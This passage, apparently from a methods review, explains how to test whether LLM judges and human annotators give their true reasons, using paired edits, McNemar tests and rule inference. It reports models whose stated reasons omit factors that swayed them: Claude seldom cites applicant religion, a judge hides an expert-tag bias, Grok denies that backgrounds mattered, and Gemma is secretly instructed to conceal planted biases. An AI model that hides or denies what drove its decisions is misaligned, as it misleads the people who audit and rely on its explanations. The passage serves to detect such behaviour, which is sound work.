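In one of the religion pairs, the applications differed by one sentence about the applicant's faith. Claude treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. The ratio was the same in both, so it can't explain the different decisions. Across all the pairs where the decision changed, Claude cited religion in its reasoning only 12.4% of the time.

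Arcuschin and colleagues report that, in loan decisions, QwQ-32B and a related model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, cited about 97% of the factors with a significant effect. This measure is lenient, because a factor counts as cited even if two thirds of the relevant reasons omit it.

Whether a model states a factor can also depend on the task. In a hiring test, good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, and 79% of the stated reasons mentioned it. In loan decisions, it raised approval by 2 to 5 points in three models, but they seldom mentioned it. An employer can openly ask for good English, but it is an awkward reason to approve a loan.

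### A worked example

To adapt the procedure to a judge that compares two responses, the developer can move a cue from one response to the other. Suppose a developer suspects that a judge favours responses with an "expert" tag. The judge sees 400 pairs twice, with the tag on Response 1 the first time and on Response 2 the second. The results of this invented test are:

| What the judge picks | Pairs |
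|---|---|
| The same response both times | 332 |
| Whichever response has the tag | 48 |
| Whichever response lacks the tag | 20 |

If the tag had no effect, the 68 flips would split about evenly, 34 each way. McNemar's test measures how far they are from an even split:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c} = \frac{(48 - 20)^2}{48 + 20} = \frac{784}{68} \approx 11.5$$

Here $b$ is the number of flips towards the tag and $c$ the number away from it. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 7 times in 10,000 ($p \approx 0.0007$). The net shift is 28 pairs in 400, or 7 percentage points.

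The developer then reads the reasons for the 68 flipped pairs and finds that 5 (7%) mention the tag. The tag affects the judge's verdicts, but the judge usually omits it from its reasons.

Some of the flips are probably noise, since a judge that samples its words can give a different verdict on an unchanged pair. If all 20 flips away from the tag are noise, about 20 of the 48 towards it are probably noise too, which leaves 28 that the tag caused. Even if all five citations belong to those 28, the citation rate is only 18%. Judging some unchanged pairs twice would show how many flips to expect from noise.

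A proper baseline can change the conclusion. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) re-examined evidence that LLM judges favour their own answers. Only 51% of the initial findings stayed significant once the baseline accounted for how judges behave when they are unsure.

Testing more factors produces more false alarms. A developer who tests 100 harmless factors at the usual 5% limit should expect about five. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide 0.05 by the number of factors, typically 30 to 190 per model. The expert tag would pass in a search of 50 factors, where the limit is 0.001, but fail in a search of 100, where it is 0.0005.

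A strict significance threshold requires a lot of data. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of the pairs flip and the threshold is 0.001, a test with 400 pairs has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 9.2 points. With 1,600 pairs, it has the same chance of detecting a shift of 4.6 points. A factor that doesn't reach significance may still have a small effect.

Using the same pairs in both conditions makes the test much more sensitive. If the developer treated the 400 verdicts with each tag position as separate samples, and the judge picked Response 1 about half the time, the same 7-point shift would give a $p$ of about 0.05. Arcuschin and colleagues calculated their 95% confidence intervals with a formula for separate samples, which makes the intervals too wide. This probably explains why 17 of their 52 significant shifts have intervals that include zero.

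### Testing the reasons that a judge does give

This procedure tests only for factors that a model leaves out of its stated reasons. It doesn't test whether the stated reasons are true, because step 3 drops openly cited factors before measuring their effects. A developer can test those factors in the same way. If a judge keeps writing "more accurate", the developer can correct the errors in the losing responses and see whether they start to win.

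| | The reasons often cite the factor | The reasons rarely cite it |
|---|---|---|
| **Changing it shifts the verdicts** | The reasons may be faithful | The judge is omitting a real reason |
| **Changing it has no detectable effect** | The judge may be fabricating a reason | No sign of a problem |

The entries under "often cite" are worded cautiously because a factor that matters in general may not have mattered in a particular pair. Failing to find an effect is convincing only if the test had enough pairs to detect one.

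A judge can also mention a factor and deny that it mattered. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' backgrounds far more often than the other models, but in loan decisions it sometimes called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". Under Arcuschin and colleagues' definition, such a denial counts as citing the factor. If the factor did change the decision, the denial is false and more misleading than not mentioning the factor, so a developer should count denials separately.

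A language model checks for citations. Its judgements matched the consensus of two human readers on 84 of 100 examples, and it was more likely to report a citation that wasn't there than to miss one.

The researchers also tested the whole procedure on biases they had planted by instructing Gemma 3 27B to secretly favour certain applicants. The procedure found 34 of the 40 hidden biases. When the instructions told the model to state its bias, the procedure correctly left out all 40. But the hidden biases were much easier to detect than a shift of 3 points, because the secret instructions told the model to always approve one kind of applicant and reject the other.

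### Edits that change more than one thing

A flip shows that the edit mattered, but the edit may have changed more than the developer intended. In one of Arcuschin and colleagues' examples, Gemma rejected a casually worded application for a holiday loan and approved a formal one. The casual applicant wanted to "just relax and have some great times", while the formal one wanted a much-needed holiday for "my family and me". The rewrite changed the tone but also added a family, and either change could have caused the flip.

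The Spanish result has a similar problem, because speaking Spanish is both a skill and a hint about ethnicity. A follow-up tested four other models on résumés that listed French, German or Mandarin instead. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German had effects between −2.5 and +2.0. This suggests that the models were responding partly to ethnicity, although each comparison used only 200 pairs and none passed the strict significance threshold.

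The texts must also be the same in every condition. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), the wording of the instructions at first seemed to change how a model treated different racial groups. The effect disappeared when the comparison used the same applications for every group.

When a factor is hard to isolate, as length is, a developer can test it with several different edits. For example, one version of a response could be shortened by cutting examples and another by cutting repetition. If both edits shift the verdict, length is a more likely cause than either kind of content. Arcuschin and colleagues had new edits written three times for nine factors, and the standard deviation of the shift averaged only 0.64 points. However, all three sets came from the same instructions, so they could share a flaw.

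The search also can't find a factor no one proposes. In five runs with one model on loans, it found a gender effect every time but an ethnicity effect only twice. Arcuschin and colleagues describe another tool, BiasScope, designed for judges. It starts with known weaknesses such as length and position, adds them to responses, and uses the judge's errors to find related weaknesses. People can add factors they suspect to either search.

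### How rating scales create and hide effects

If the judge gives scores instead of picking a winner, the limits of the scale can produce a false result. Suppose an expert tag raises a judge's opinion of any response by one point, but the highest score is 5. A short response rises from 3 to 4, while a long one that starts at 4.5 can gain only half a point. The developer would wrongly conclude that the tag helps short responses more, even though it raises the judge's opinion of both equally.

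Rounding has a similar effect. With whole-number scores, a rise from 3.4 to 3.6 shows up as a full point, but the larger rise from 3.6 to 4.4 doesn't show up at all.

*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) studies this problem in audits of how models treat people with different combinations of attributes. Floors, ceilings and rounding can make two attributes seem to interact when their effects are only additive. Methods that varied one attribute at a time flagged hundreds of combinations, and the paper's test for interactions confirmed only 3% of them.

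Two judges can also use the same scale differently. In *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that encourage users to become emotionally attached to them, one judge gave ordinary control conversations an average score of 0.29, and another gave them 1.21. The judges ranked the chatbots almost identically. But in one set of 24 comparisons between test and control conversations, 22 were significant with the first judge and 12 with the second. The second judge's high control scores left less room for differences, and some effects changed direction.

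One safeguard is to repeat the analysis without the scores near either end of the scale. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), which tested whether earlier scores influence a judge, found that scores still dropped by an average of 0.23 points without the cases near the ceiling, so the ceiling couldn't explain the whole drop.

Direct comparisons avoid these limits and can reveal preferences that scores hide. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), every judge that compared two speech recordings preferred the louder one when the difference was 6 decibels, but separate scores often showed no such preference. However, a judge making a comparison can only pick a winner. It may notice a change and still return the same verdict, as *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) points out. A developer who can read the model's probabilities for each verdict will see shifts too small to flip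 the verdict.

### Inferring the reasons from the labels

Other methods search for rules that would reproduce the judge's labels, without using what the judge wrote. They are closer to Movva and colleagues' search for features that predict annotators' choices than to Feuer and colleagues' regression, which uses the judge's own criterion scores.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, express the rules in plain language. In constitutional AI, a model judges responses by a written list of principles, called a constitution. The inverse method infers the principles from the labels. A language model reads each pair and its label, then suggests principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group. The model then judges all the pairs by each remaining principle. The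 researchers discard principles that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs, rank the rest by the number of labels they predict correctly minus the number they predict incorrectly, and keep the top few.

To check the result, they have a model label new pairs using only these principles. On human labels from the AlpacaEval dataset, GPT-4o did about as well with the principles as without them. It already agreed with most of the labels, so this was a poor test of whether the principles explained anything. The researchers therefore reversed every label and started again:

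| Pairs used to find the principles / to test them | Agreement without principles | Agreement with principles | Agreement from always reversing the model's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 / 65 | 27% | 66% | 73% |
| 324 / 324 | 34% | 61% | 66% |

The last column is calculated from the first set of percentages, because a model that agrees with 27% of the labels would agree with 73% if it always chose the other response. The principles captured much of the reversal, but they predicted the labels less accurately than the single instruction "pick the one you think is worse". They provide little evidence about the finer reasons behind people's choices.

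The suggested principles are also rationalizations, since the model writes them after seeing which response won. Testing them on other pairs removes those that fit only one case, but not those that predict the labels without causing them.

When longer responses usually win, more labels can't show whether the judge likes length or the longer responses are better, as *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) explains. A tester can isolate the effect of position, though, by reversing the order of the responses without changing them.

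*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) gets closer to causes by altering the input to judges that decide whether a prompt is harmful. The first of its two methods, CLoVE, explains one verdict at a time. For example, when a judge wrongly flagged a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking, CLoVE's explanation was "harmful BECAUSE cutting off heads, distressing imagery DESPITE culinary context, genuine inquiry".

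In the first method, a language model separate from the judge suggests concepts for and against a verdict. A standard technique called LIME removes words from the prompt to see which ones affect the judge, and another language model keeps only the concepts that those words support. The second method, GloVE, then merges similar concepts from many explanations into a short set of rules that describe the judge as a whole.

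The rules reproduced between 71% and 98% of the decisions of one judge, Granite Guardian, depending on the dataset. They reproduced only 57% of the decisions of another, Llama Guard, on a dataset of moderation examples from OpenAI. The 98% was on HarmBench, which consists of harmful requests, so a rule that called everything harmful would probably have done almost as well. The check on causes is also indirect, because LIME tests words, but a language model decides whether those words amount to "distressing imagery". A developer could test the concept itself by rewriting the prompt without it and running the judge again.

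### Showing people what a model inferred about them

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let people correct the reasons inferred from their choices. A language model lists reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, then condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films. The researchers then find the embedding direction that corresponds to each dimension. After a person makes a choice, the program shows what it has inferred, for example that they like emotional films, and the person can confirm, remove or change it.

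The model then looks for weights $\theta$ on the dimensions that minimize

$$-\sum_t \log P(\text{choice}_t \mid \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta - \bar\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss on the person's choices, and the second keeps the weights small. In the third, $\bar\theta$ contains the weights implied by the person's corrections, and $\mu$ sets how much this self-description counts relative to the choices.

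In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, the named dimensions were better than random ones at predicting choices the model had not been given. People's corrections improved the predictions further. This is good evidence that the corrections contained real self-knowledge, because rationalizations of past choices would probably not help predict new ones.

However, people could correct only the dimensions on the screen. If they also favoured whichever film came first, they had no way to report it. Chatbot responses may also be harder to compare. The named dimensions covered 14% to 17% of the variation between options for dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% for chatbot responses. The 6% is a share of the differences between responses, not of what people care about, so the named dimensions could still include the ones that matter most. The two experiments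 did not test this on chatbot responses.

### Testing human annotators

A developer can show annotators some pairs again with the order reversed, weeks later so that they are less likely to remember them. If an annotator picks the same *position* both times, order may have decided the label, which makes any reason they gave about quality doubtful. If many annotators do this, position is clearly affecting the labels. Repeats also show how much each person's choices vary by chance. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), an LLM judge and a human rater differed on individual items by about as much as the rater differed from their own earlier scores. The paper therefore draws no conclusions from single items.

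For other factors, the developer can randomly assign people to see different versions of a pair. Researchers have long used this design to study discrimination. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a 2004 field experiment that put Black-sounding or white-sounding names on résumés and found that those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks from employers.

This design requires a larger study. Suppose annotators choose Response 1 half the time, and an expert tag raises this to 57%. Detecting that difference with 80% probability takes about 800 judgements of each version, or 1,600 in all. Testing an LLM judge that flipped as often as the one in the worked example would take about 270 pairs, or 540 judgements.

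The experiment also can't identify which people the tag swayed, so the developer still doesn't know which individual rationales are false. At least 7 of every 57 people who chose the tagged response, or 12%, would not have chosen it without the tag. If only 1% of the reasons mention the tag, most of the people it swayed must have left it out.

To test individual annotators, the developer can compare the weights each one states with weights fitted to their choices, as Morris and colleagues did for homes and films. This requires many choices from each annotator, on pairs that vary a few factors independently. Some of these factors should be ones annotators would be reluctant to cite, such as position or length. Otherwise the test covers only the reasons people are most likely to be aware of.

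A developer can test an annotator's reasons by comparing them with outsiders' explanations, as in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments. The developer shows the outsiders the same pairs and guidelines, but not the annotator's reasons, and asks them why the annotator chose each winning response. Someone then uses each set of reasons to predict the annotator's choices on new pairs. The annotator's reasons pass the test only if they lead to better predictions than the outsiders' reasons do.
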